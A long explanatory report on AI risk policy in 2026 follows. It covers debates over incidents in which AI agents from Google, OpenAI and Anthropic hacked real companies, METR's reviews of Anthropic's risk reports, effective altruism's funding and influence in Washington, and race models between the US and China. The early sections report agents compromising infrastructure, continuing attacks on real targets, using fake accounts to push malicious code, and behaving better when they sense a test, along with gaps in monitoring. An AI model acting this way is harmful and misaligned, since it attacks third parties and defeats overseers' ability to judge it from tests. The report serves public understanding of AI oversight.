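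The second reading is that these were ordinary engineering failures. Google said that Gemini's behaviour was not misalignment, according to Eastern Eye's *How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?*. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) blames human error. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, whose writers have spent their careers arguing with environmentalists about catastrophe, finds little evidence that the agents at Hugging Face acted of their own volition. It accepts that AI carries real risks but expects them to look much like older ones, with remedies readily available. Jensen Huang holds roughly the same view.

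The best evidence for it also comes from OpenAI. When the company repeated the hacking tests with the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT, the tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold in some cases. OpenAI also says that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, though it made that estimate after it knew what to look for. But running a hundred times as many agents would cancel out a hundredfold improvement. OpenAI also concluded that alignment had failed as much as security had, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*.

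Anthropic gave Congress a version of the engineering explanation. It wrote that its own incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", and later walked this back, according to a complaint by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin included in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

On the third reading, the companies were negligent and the law should treat them accordingly. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs. One of its teams had seen an agent using the message board in late May, but the leaders who dealt with the July breakdown did not understand what that meant. The company had monitors that read models' reasoning but did not run them on these tests. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in October and wrote that AI companies "aren't being nearly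 careful enough". thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* notes that Robinson isn't especially worried about extinction. Someone can hold this view and still think Christiano is quite wrong about takeovers.

It is unclear whether existing law would punish anyone much. Courts normally make a negligent company pay for the damage it caused, and here the damage was small. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, even praised OpenAI's cooperation, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Hacking laws generally require intent, which is hard to prove when a company didn't know its agents were hacking. This gap is a reason to take Josh Hawley's proposal on recklessness seriously.

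Some commentators suspected that the incidents were a stunt to show off powerful products, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. That fits the facts poorly, because Hugging Face made its disclosure before OpenAI did, and Google tried to keep its incidents quiet.

The three serious readings lead to different expectations.

| Reading | As models become more capable | After companies improve their tests |
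|---|---|---|
| Early signs of loss of control | Incidents become more serious, and deception becomes harder to spot | Some agents get past the new barriers or misbehave in ordinary use |
| Engineering failure | Severity depends on containment much more than on capability | Incidents become rare and minor |
| Negligence | Incidents cluster at companies that cut corners, and investigators keep finding ignored warnings | Improvements fade unless careless companies pay a penalty |

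### Where the arguments part

Almost nobody disputes what the agents did. Such agreement about the facts is typical of arguments about AI risk, according to *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026). The paper first appeared in December 2025, before most of these incidents, and was revised in September 2026.

The study used long interviews with scientists and technology executives from the Lex Fridman podcast. Several language models extracted the guests' 1,943 conclusions about AI and the premises behind each one. The models sorted the premises into definitions, current facts, forecasts, causal claims and value judgements. They also supplied unstated premises, which they found behind 76% of the conclusions. Two human coders checked the results for a sample of thirty speakers.

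On existential risk the guests reached 87 optimistic conclusions, 106 pessimistic ones and 16 neutral ones. Matching every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one gives

87 × 106 = 9,222 pairs,

and removing 40 pairs in which one person held both leaves 9,182. The models judged that the two conclusions contradicted each other in 82% of these pairs, compared with 37% for jobs and 26% for human relationships. The pairs reuse the same 193 conclusions, so this does not amount to thousands of separate disputes. It does suggest that optimists and pessimists about extinction are answering the same question, whereas those who argue about AI companions are often talking about different things.

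Koçak and colleagues then looked for the root of each disagreement, a point the two people would still dispute if they settled everything else. The roots were mostly forecasts and claims about causes in disagreements about existential risk, while values and definitions mattered much more in those about relationships.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, thinks the risks are overstated, while the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks nobody can control superintelligence indefinitely. Both regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree about what current AI can do, but they disagree about how fast capabilities will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure. LeCun expects gradual progress in which defenders answer each new threat, much as spam filters answered spam. Yampolskiy replies that there is no second attempt after an existential failure, and that permanent safety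 would require enormously complex software to run without a single bug for a century or more.

People recovered from every incident described here, as LeCun would expect. But Yampolskiy's argument is about far more capable systems, so the recoveries don't refute it, and both men can read the same post-mortem without changing their minds.

The study is a limited guide to politics because it describes arguments without testing whether they are sound, and because Fridman's guests are mostly technical people. Senators probably argue more about values, especially who deserves blame, the question on which the negligence reading differs most from the other two.

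### A low risk, for now

In its second risk report, published in August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the danger from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). The non-profit METR reviewed that part of the report in October.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's best guess that Anthropic had assessed the risk correctly. They based this mainly on the models not yet being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led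 them to think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

This is limited comfort because the models are safe due to their weakness, which AI companies are working hard to remove. If good monitoring kept the risk low, a more capable model might be safe too, provided the monitoring kept up, but when safety depends on weakness, each improvement reduces the margin of safety. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

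In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined another part of the report, on the risk from AI that automates research. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised METR's wider findings in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He wrote that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own, but that development could by default accelerate further.

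The October review was fairly lightweight. METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. The Blaze's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026) also questions METR's independence, because METR grew out of a research centre led by Christiano, who once shared a house with Dario Amodei. Ties like these could make METR too kind to Anthropic or too ready to see danger in AI. METR concluded that the risk is low and Anthropic's evidence is poor, which doesn't fit either bias very well.

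### What should change people's minds

People who see the incidents as early signs of loss of control should worry less if several more capable generations of models pass without worse incidents. There is already some evidence of this kind, as newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5 when researchers replayed the AISI scenario. But the newer models also said more often that they were being tested, and Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). If a model behaves well because it recognises a test, researchers learn little about how it will behave elsewhere. Records of ordinary use, where agents have real work and real opportunities to misbehave, would be much more persuasive.

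Someone who blames the incidents on engineering would be most troubled by a similar attack in ordinary use, with safeguards on and the system correctly configured. Nobody has reported one on the scale of the Hugging Face incident. But the comparison between Gemini and Mythos 5 should already raise doubts for this person. Both models reached real targets because of how people had set up the tests, but the setup can't explain why they then behaved differently. Gemini stopped after identifying the companies as real, while Mythos 5 kept attacking in replays where it was told the target was a real person.

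A serious incident at an organisation that took every reasonable precaution would be evidence against blaming negligence. The incident at AISI is a partial example. AISI is a public body with no product to sell and no competitors, yet it left internet access open and did not monitor the test live. It admits that it was too slow to revisit that decision as models improved, so a strict critic could call it careless too. But penalties designed to stop companies from putting profit before safety would not have prevented its mistake.

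## The role of effective altruism in AI policy

Paul Christiano, the evaluation group METR and several of Anthropic's founders have ties to effective altruism (EA), a philosophical and charitable movement that uses evidence and reasoning to do the most good. Christiano and METR have both helped the public understand the incidents of 2026. In September, Trump's allies began blaming EA for the alarm about AI. They are right that the movement has had a lot of influence, which is unusually well documented because its main funder published much of the record.

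### From a drowning child to the far future

Effective altruism grew out of a 1972 argument by the Australian philosopher Peter Singer. Most people agree that you should save a drowning child even if it ruins your clothes. Singer argued that distance makes no moral difference, so you should also give up comforts to save lives in other countries, as The Standard explains.

People persuaded by that argument still have to decide where to give. In 2007 Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld quit jobs in finance to start GiveWell, which estimates how much good charities do with each dollar. In 2009 the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10% of their income. Singer, in *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*, recalls that the Oxford group found some charities to be hundreds of times more effective than others.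 He adds that GiveWell credits its donors with $2.6 billion in gifts, which it expects to save more than 340,000 lives, which works out to about $7,600 per life.

MacAskill considers effective altruism's basic principle uncontroversial. In Mounk's *William MacAskill on Effective Altruism*, he says the real disagreements are about what follows from it, such as which causes and careers to choose. Effective altruists look for problems that are large, neglected and possible to make progress on. Those criteria led many from global poverty to factory farming, because farms keep enormous numbers of animals and few donors care about them.

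The same criteria led others to the risk of human extinction. Some of these people are longtermists, who think protecting future generations should be a top priority today. Suppose that a trillion people will live in the future if humanity survives, and that a project would reduce the chance of extinction by one in a million. The expected benefit is

1,000,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 1,000,000 lives.

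Saving a million lives through GiveWell's charities would cost about $7.6 billion, so a longtermist could prefer a project to reduce extinction risk even if it cost several billion dollars.

Many people would reject the assumption that failing to bring someone into existence is as bad as letting someone die. Nobody can measure a one-in-a-million change in the chance of extinction, so the answer also depends on a guess. An *Economist* editorial, reprinted in Hindustan Times as *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*, similarly complains that in crude moral arithmetic, even a tiny chance of extinction outweighs the needs of people alive now.

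Effective altruists became concerned about AI risk largely through rationalism, an online community that formed around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had warned since the 2000s that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity. The two movements share many members. The problem looked large and very neglected, though it was much less clear that money could help. Some effective altruists needed persuading. Nadav Brandes, a genetics researcher, found the focus on AI "a little bit off-putting" at first and now thinks he was wrong, according to Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026).

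People can worry about AI without being longtermists, who give great weight to the interests of people who don't exist yet. If AI has even a 1% chance of killing everyone within a decade, the expected toll is about 80 million people who are already alive.

### Money

Most of the movement's money for AI safety has come from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Their foundation, Good Ventures, formed a partnership with GiveWell that became Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy became an independent organisation in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017) and changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025. For most of its history it worked primarily as "outsourced staff" for the couple's foundation, though it now has other donors, according to its own *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025). It has directed more than $4 billion across all its causes since 2014, according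 to a Coefficient Giving press release (2025).

Open Philanthropy, a funder associated with effective altruism, made one of its early AI grants to OpenAI. Politico's 2023 investigation, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, lists other grants, mostly to research and policy groups.

| Recipient | Grant | What the money was for |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $30 million over three years, from 2017 | General support, with a board seat for Karnofsky |
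| Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Georgetown University | $55 million before its 2019 launch, $42 million in 2021 | Nearly all the think tank's funding |
| Center for AI Safety | $5.2 million in late 2022 | Support for the group that organised the 2023 statement on extinction |
| Horizon Institute for Public Service | Nearly $3 million in 2022 | The first group of technology fellows in Washington |
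| RAND Corporation | $15.5 million in spring 2023 | $5.5 million for research on AI risk and $10 million for biosecurity |
| Resolution | $160 million in 2026 | Alignment research under Geoffrey Irving |

Coefficient Giving's commitments to technical AI safety, security and building up the field have since grown from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. The organisation expected to pass $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone. Most of this money funds research, and much less goes to lobbying than a critic might assume from the total. But the organisation has also hired Caleb Watney to lead its AI policy work in Washington.

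Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP that for many years global health has received much more of the movement's money than AI. That may be changing. A billion dollars in one year is more than a third of the total GiveWell says its donors have given to the charities it recommends.

The other famous donor was Sam Bankman-Fried, who said he had gone into finance to make a fortune to give away. He bought 13.5% of Anthropic for $500 million, valuing the company at about $3.7 billion. HeadTopics' *Sam Bankman-Fried Missed $35 Billion Anthropic Windfall After FTX Sold Stake* dates the purchase to late 2021, while Protos' *Amazon’s $190B Anthropic stake has links to SBF* dates it to April 2022. The money belonged to customers of his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, which collapsed in November 2022, and he is now serving 25 years in prison for fraud. The executives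 handling FTX's bankruptcy sold the whole stake for $1.34 billion in 2024.

Bankman-Fried's charity also gave $1.25 million to METR's predecessor in July 2022. METR returned it in 2024, saying the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors. Protos adds that METR still receives money from Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving, which is relevant to its judgments about how dangerous AI is.

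### Staff in Washington

Since 1970, federal law has let non-profits pay the salaries of people who work temporarily in government. The Horizon Institute uses this law to place specialists, mostly in AI and biotechnology, for one or two years. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* describes these placements as an attempt to make up for Congress's lack of technical expertise.

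By October 2023, Horizon had fellows working for the three senators who led on AI legislation under Majority Leader Chuck Schumer, according to Politico. Other fellows worked at the Pentagon, the State Department and the Department of Homeland Security. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* later counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. Good Ventures gave Horizon another $11.8 million in 2023.

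The fellows' effect on policy is harder to show. Horizon's own profiles mention two who worked on export controls, one for a House committee and one at the Commerce Department bureau that enforces them. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, hosted a fellow and later introduced a bill to give American buyers priority for the most advanced chips. His office did not respond when the Washington Examiner asked whether the fellow had a part in it. Many security hawks with no interest in effective altruism want similar controls, so the bill alone is weak evidence of the fellow's influence.

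Horizon says it takes no policy positions and does not screen applicants for their views on AI risk, and some of its fellows have written against apocalyptic arguments. But in an August 2022 document, Open Philanthropy invited candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks", while also promising ideological diversity.

The evidence of influence is stronger for RAND, a think tank that has long advised the US government. Its chief executive, Jason Matheny, said at an internal meeting in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls and a key executive action" due the following week. Joe Biden signed his executive order on AI at the end of that month. Jeff Alstott, a RAND researcher, had also sent a plan for licensing AI developers to about 40 congressional staffers of both parties. He asked other recipients to keep it off the public internet.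 RAND said this was because the plan was unfinished.

Congress did not enact the licensing plan. Advisers with good access could help write a policy, but they could not stop the next president from reversing it, as Trump did when he revoked Biden's order.

### Karnofsky and the Amodeis

The personal ties are close, and Open Philanthropy disclosed the most important ones early. When it explained its grant to OpenAI, Open Philanthropy (2017) noted that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers. Both lived in the same house as Open Philanthropy's executive director, Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

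The Amodeis later left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic. Moskovitz joined a $124 million investment round in the company in 2021 and promised to put any returns back into philanthropy. In 2023 Luke Muehlhauser, a senior officer at Open Philanthropy, held one of four seats on Anthropic's board, and Matheny joined the trust that oversees the company. Open Philanthropy's spokesperson said that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic, and RAND said the same of Matheny.

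Holden Karnofsky left the funder Open Philanthropy for the Carnegie Endowment (Open Philanthropy, *Holden Karnofsky is Leaving Open Phil for the Carnegie Endowment*). He now works at Anthropic, where his wife is president. The same small circle has therefore funded AI safety research, advised on AI policy and run a company that would have to follow any new rules, though these relationships don't show that anyone acted dishonestly.

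The circle also shared a strategy of seeking influence through organisations at the frontier of AI development. Open Philanthropy wrote that its case for the OpenAI grant depended on the chance to "help play a role in OpenAI's approach to safety and governance issues". It expected frontier organisations to have far more influence than those that worked only on risk. Anthropic's "race to the top" is based on a similar expectation.

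According to *The Economist*, effective altruists probably accelerated AI by helping to start OpenAI and Anthropic, because more laboratories meant more competition. If so, the movement's largest effect on AI may have been to speed up its development, even though the White House accuses effective altruists of trying to slow it down.

### The September campaign

Gold (2026), in *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign*, reported that the administration was casting effective altruists as the enemy. In mid-September a Pentagon account posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X, with a picture of Trump saluting. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from "a deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian" (Scribner, 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*). David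 Sacks spoke of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of groups that want stricter regulation.

Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, has called effective altruism "defective altruism". He has also accused it of "sanctimonious rhetoric" meant to "strong arm the United States military into submission" (Forlini, 2026, *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*). His criticism is consistent with the Pentagon's separate quarrel with Anthropic over military uses of its models.

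The following week a memo began to circulate in the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026) obtained a copy and reported in *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* that its author was a political adviser to Trump who does not work there. The memo is therefore evidence of what some of Trump's allies wanted him to think, not a statement of government policy.

The adviser wrote that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and puts "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families". (Some effective altruists try to reduce the suffering of farmed shrimp.) The memo covers abortion, veganism and rights for "digital minds", but does not directly link Amodei to any of them. A section on his family's connections is titled "The Anthropic knot".

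The adviser also named Amodei as one of the people who "built" the movement's network, and AFP reports that people regard him as a key figure in its early days. But other people founded GiveWell and Giving What We Can, and the 2017 disclosure shows Amodei as a friend of the main funder's director and an adviser on technical questions, which makes him an insider rather than a builder of the network.

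The campaign did not end the administration's dealings with the company. Before the end of September Anthropic had signed Trump's voluntary accord.

### Influence without consent

A much better objection than the one about shrimp is that one couple's fortune paid for a large part of a new field, including the people who advised legislators, the think tanks that supplied outside expertise and some of the groups that campaigned for public attention. Moskovitz also invested in one of the companies that those legislators might regulate. Voters did not choose any of these people and had little chance of knowing who paid them.

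Effective altruists also differ from the country they hope to influence. Forlini reports that in a 2024 survey by the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, 70% of members leaned left, 68.8% were men, 75% were white, and the average age was 32.4. The survey may not represent grant-makers or Horizon fellows, but it gives conservatives a fair reason to ask whose values the movement's money promotes.

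Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the defence software company Palantir and a Trump ally, compares AI safety to Marxism-Leninism. He argues that in both, a small enlightened group claims special knowledge of the future and concludes that it must restrain everyone else for their own good, according to ABC Color's *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* (2026). *The Economist*, making the point more carefully, credits effective altruists with predicting AI's rapid progress but fears that people who believe they act for trillions of others may stop listening to the people around them. It notes that a small group of people can optimise for a single wrong goal, just as effective altruists worry that machines will.

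Some of effective altruism's harshest critics are on the left. Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, argues that Silicon Valley's elite embraced the movement because it justified hoarding wealth and building an oligarchy. Futrelle (2026), in *What's the Matter With Effective Altruism?*, thinks its excesses are far worse than the doomerism that Trump complains about. A Democratic donor who has invested in an AI company told Curi and Caputo that effective altruists' beliefs are "crazy" and "dangerous", though such investors have a financial reason to dislike a slowdown in AI development.

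These critics disagree about whom the network helps. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared in 2023 that licensing would entrench OpenAI and Anthropic, while Trump's allies fear that regulation would stifle the industry. They could both be right, because licensing might slow every company down but hurt small ones most. Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, replied that rules aimed at frontier models would burden the richest companies and spare start-ups, which build less dangerous systems. Anthropic did not always follow the network's line. Jack Clark, one of its founders, opposed licensing that June because it looked like "picking winners".

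Members of Congress chose to host the fellows and could ignore their advice. More of the fellows worked for Republicans than for Democrats, which doesn't suggest a plan to help one party. Other groups, such as the American Association for the Advancement of Science, also pay for congressional fellows, and technology companies now spend heavily on elections.

None of this fully answers the objection, because other people's private influence over government doesn't make this influence more democratic. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, thinks congressional fellows should not work on subjects in which their funder has a policy interest. That rule would apply equally to a fellow paid by a chipmaker. David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman, asked for full disclosure of where the fellows come from, which would be easier. Congress could also pay for its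 own experts. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder, has said he hopes programmes like his will one day be unnecessary.

### What Anthropic denies

In 2025, Daniela Amodei said of the term "effective altruist", "I don't identify with that terminology." Amanda Askell, a philosopher at Anthropic who helps write the document that sets out how Claude should behave, has said effective altruism is "not a theme of the organization". Dario Amodei has also insisted that he isn't a member of the movement.

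The denials may well be sincere, but they are weak evidence of how close someone is to the movement, which has no leader and whose ideas anyone can hold without joining. Amodei rejects the name but has close friends, early investors and a brother-in-law from the movement. His critics would do better to look at his positions, which a reader can assess without deciding what to call him. He rejects a pause, expects AI to cure most major diseases and wants elected governments to write the rules.

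Peter Singer told AP that it is a "complete mischaracterization" to say effective altruism is all about AI safety, which he does not consider its majority element, according to Mint's *Peter Singer, a champion of effective altruism, brings his giving movement*. His view fits the movement's history and what many members do, but the part that worked on AI is still the relevant one for understanding who influenced AI policy.

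### Did the movement build an "AI-doom pipeline"?

The idea that machines might escape human control is much older than effective altruism. Singer points out that Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, warned about it in the 1950s. In 1965, more than 40 years before GiveWell opened, the British mathematician I. J. Good described recursive self-improvement, in which an "ultraintelligent machine" could design still better machines. He called this an intelligence explosion. He added that such a machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Yudkowsky was also making his case before the effective altruism movement existed.

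Effective altruists built much of the profession concerned with catastrophic AI risk. They funded research groups, trained staff and created paid work for people worried about AI. Brandes, who admires their work, told AFP that without them "nobody would still today take this issue very seriously". The memo also treats the movement as important but does not welcome its influence.

The fullest recent version of the pipeline claim is *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, published in The Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper. The article traces connections behind the employees' July statement, the independent investigation of the Hugging Face attack and Jacob Coxon's resignation. It notes that two non-profits with links to the movement supported the statement, and that *The Wall Street Journal* published an interview with Coxon 18 minutes before he posted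 his thread from an account less than a week old.

The timing is good evidence that Coxon planned his publicity, as people who resign in protest often do. It is much weaker evidence that a network planned the whole summer. Some of the ties are very thin, such as having an account on the Effective Altruism Forum. Because the movement funded AI safety for a decade, most people who know the subject well will have some connection to it. The Stanford Review would therefore have found many ties even if no one had coordinated. To show coordination, it would need messages, instructions or payments for particular actions.

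An effective altruist pipeline also can't explain everyone who is worried about AI. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were famous for their work on AI before they warned about it. Pope Leo XIV and Josh Hawley object to the industry on religious and civic grounds that don't depend on calculations about trillions of future people. In one recent poll, most Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity.

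Some of this breadth still traces back to the same few groups. The Center for AI Safety, which organised the statement that Hinton and Bengio signed, received money from Open Philanthropy. Tucker Carlson heard the extinction argument from Nate Soares, whose institute Yudkowsky co-founded. Effective altruists and the related rationalist community brought the argument to new audiences, many of whom had their own reasons to find it convincing.

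How people came to hold a belief can affect how much weight to give their opinion, even though it doesn't determine whether the belief is true. Ten experts who learned an argument from one another provide weaker evidence than ten who reached it separately. This matters for estimates like Evan Hubinger's 10%, which rest on personal judgement, but much less for the attack on Hugging Face, which the company reported before it knew that OpenAI's agents were responsible.

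## Competition with China and between companies

Opponents of a slowdown say that China would keep developing AI anyway, and AI companies say much the same about each other. Axios calls this "the classic prisoner's dilemma", in which each side does what is best for itself and both end up worse off. Whether that description fits depends on how bad a disaster would be and how well each side can verify what the other is doing.

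### A race between two players

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states that each decide whether to race towards superintelligence or pause for safety work. The example below uses their equations with round numbers. Two equally strong rivals, A and B, face these rules:

- Building superintelligence first, and safely, is worth 100 points. Coming second is worth nothing.
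- If both make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of winning. A side that races against a paused rival wins 80% of the time. The paused side can still win, because its pause is temporary.
- If the winner raced, there is a 15% chance of a disaster that hurts both sides equally. If the winner paused, there is no such risk.

The 15% comes from Roussel and colleagues, who base it on surveys of AI researchers.

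Suppose each side would lose 100 points in a disaster. If A races while B pauses, A wins 80% of the time, and a win is worth an average of (85% × 100) − (15% × 100) = 70 points. A can therefore expect 0.8 × 70 = 56 points.

| Disaster costs 100 | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | A 50, B 50 | A 8, B 56 |
| **A races** | A 56, B 8 | A 27.5, B 27.5 |

A gets more points by racing whatever B does, and the same is true of B. So both race and get 27.5 points each, although they would get 50 each if both paused. Fear explains this more than greed does, because A would gain only 6 points by racing if B paused but would lose 19.5 by pausing if B raced.

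Now suppose a disaster would cost 200 points.

| Disaster costs 200 | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | A 50, B 50 | A −4, B 44 |
| **A races** | A 44, B −4 | A 12.5, B 12.5 |

A now prefers to pause if B pauses, but still prefers to race if B races. Both sides pausing and both sides racing are stable outcomes, so each side's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. A should pause only if it is at least 73% confident that B will. If A would lose 500 points in a disaster, 15% confidence is enough, and if it would lose more than 750, it should pause even if it knows that B is racing.

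*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic. In its model, a disaster harms all players equally, so they race however bad it would be. The example helps explain the disagreement. When B is racing, A can cut the chance of disaster only from 15% to 12% by pausing, so the harm has to be very large before A will pause alone. If pausing alone didn't reduce the risk at all, no amount of harm would be enough to make A do it. One remedy in the paper is to share the prize. In the example, a pause by both sides becomes stable once the harm from a disaster reaches 150 points. If coming second were worth 30 points instead of nothing, 75 would be enough.

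Verification helps in both tables. When a disaster costs 200 points, inspections can give each side the confidence it needs. When it costs 100, a side gains by cheating on an agreement only if the other doesn't notice. If B discovered the cheating and started racing before A had gained an advantage, A would end up with 27.5 points instead of the 56 it would get by cheating undetected. A 22% chance of discovery that early would be enough to make cheating worse, on average, than keeping the agreement.

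### Companies

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its 2023 promise to pause development if its models advanced faster than its ability to keep them safe. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, explained that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines when two companies that care only about profit would slow down without a government making them. In its model, safety research advances at a steady rate. A risk of disaster appears once the more capable company gets ahead of that research, and a disaster would end both companies' profits for good. If the risk is low, both companies race. At intermediate levels, they might race or slow down, depending on what each expects the other to do, as in the second table.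 If the risk is high, racing is no longer stable for the two companies, but slowing down together is.

This is more hopeful than the usual account of the industry, but it depends on the companies agreeing about the risk. A chief executive who thinks the risk is zero will race even if it is actually high. There are also more than two frontier companies, and Roussel and colleagues expect more competitors to make restraint harder.

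Fudenberg and Koh also find that secrecy makes pacing harder. If a company can develop a model for months before releasing it, it can build a large lead before its rival notices. That is a good argument for embedded evaluators, who can see models that the public can't.

Competition between companies is easier to restrain than competition between the United States and China, because a government can impose the same limit on all the companies at once and nobody can impose one on both countries.

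### Checking on a rival country

An inspector would mostly look for chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes monitoring declared data centres as feasible, since inspectors can watch the chips and, as a last resort, cut the power. Tracking new chips is feasible too, because one Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced lithography machines and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced logic chips.

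Finding chips that are already hidden is harder. Satellites reliably spot data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 advanced chips, but might miss smaller ones. Using public sources and looking only for large sites, the research group Epoch AI located the buildings that house 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Spies and inspectors would find more, but if developers learn to build dangerous models with fewer chips, there will be more buildings to search.

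An international limit on the speed of recursive self-improvement would need inspectors inside data centres. The New Indian Express points out that the arms treaties Amodei cites as a precedent limited missiles, which satellites can count. Counting chips doesn't show what they are used for, and a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where an AI is answering users' questions.

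A pause could also become harder to sustain the longer it lasts. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause during which both countries stop improving their models but keep installing chips. The later a country cheats, the more computing power it has and the less time the other has to respond. In the paper's main example, a follower six months behind would initially need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped, because it has less to copy as it gets closer. Two years into the pause, it would need less than six. After about 19 months, deterring a secret advance costs more than the agreement is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this limit to nearly 32 months, while doubling it makes the agreement fail from the start.

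Gan took the inputs from a scenario, so the number of months matters much less than the direction. A treaty that limited only training would get weaker every year. Limiting new chips as well would slow that weakening, but it would ask much more of either country.

### How far behind China is

Chinese models trail the best American ones by about seven months on average, according to Epoch AI's estimate in ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, published on 3 December. The article adds two months to this estimate because American companies often hold back their best models before release. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the gap at six and a half months. WYSO's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that some measures show no gap, but most of the estimates ChinaTalk surveys are close to Epoch's.

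America's leading companies have about 16 times as much computing power as China's. By one estimate cited in ChinaTalk, this should give them a lead of about 13 months, but Chinese companies recover half of it through distillation (training a model on the outputs of a better one). Chinese companies also save money by waiting for training data to get cheaper and for American companies to prove that a technique works.

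Chinese companies learn from new American models, which undermines the assumption that China would carry on at the same speed if America slowed down. If American companies held back new models for six months, Chinese companies would have fewer to learn from. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on American computing power or automated research would shrink America's lead but probably wouldn't eliminate it.

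There are two reasons for caution. China seems to have copied most from American AI, and to be closest to matching it, in writing software, the skill that matters most for automating AI research. Anthropic also says early evidence suggests that its new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90–99%. If such defences hold, China will fall further behind at first, but its progress will depend less on America's, so an American slowdown would slow China less.

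### Four conclusions about China

Trump concludes that the United States should race. In the example, racing is the right choice whatever China does if the winner takes everything and the danger is a hoax. His chip policy is less consistent with racing. In January his administration moved to let Nvidia sell its H200 processors to China, which Amodei compared to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea" in Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is 'Crazy'* (2026). It is strange to sell China what it most lacks if the United States is only six to nine months ahead and "every month counts", as David Sacks has said.

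Amodei wants to slow AI development while keeping the lead over China. He asks Washington to block sales to China of powerful chips and the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad. An Anthropic representative told the Senate in December 2025 that chips were the most significant factor the United States could control (Chhabra, 2025). In an early 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei said that chip controls and worry about a race "aren't really opposed".

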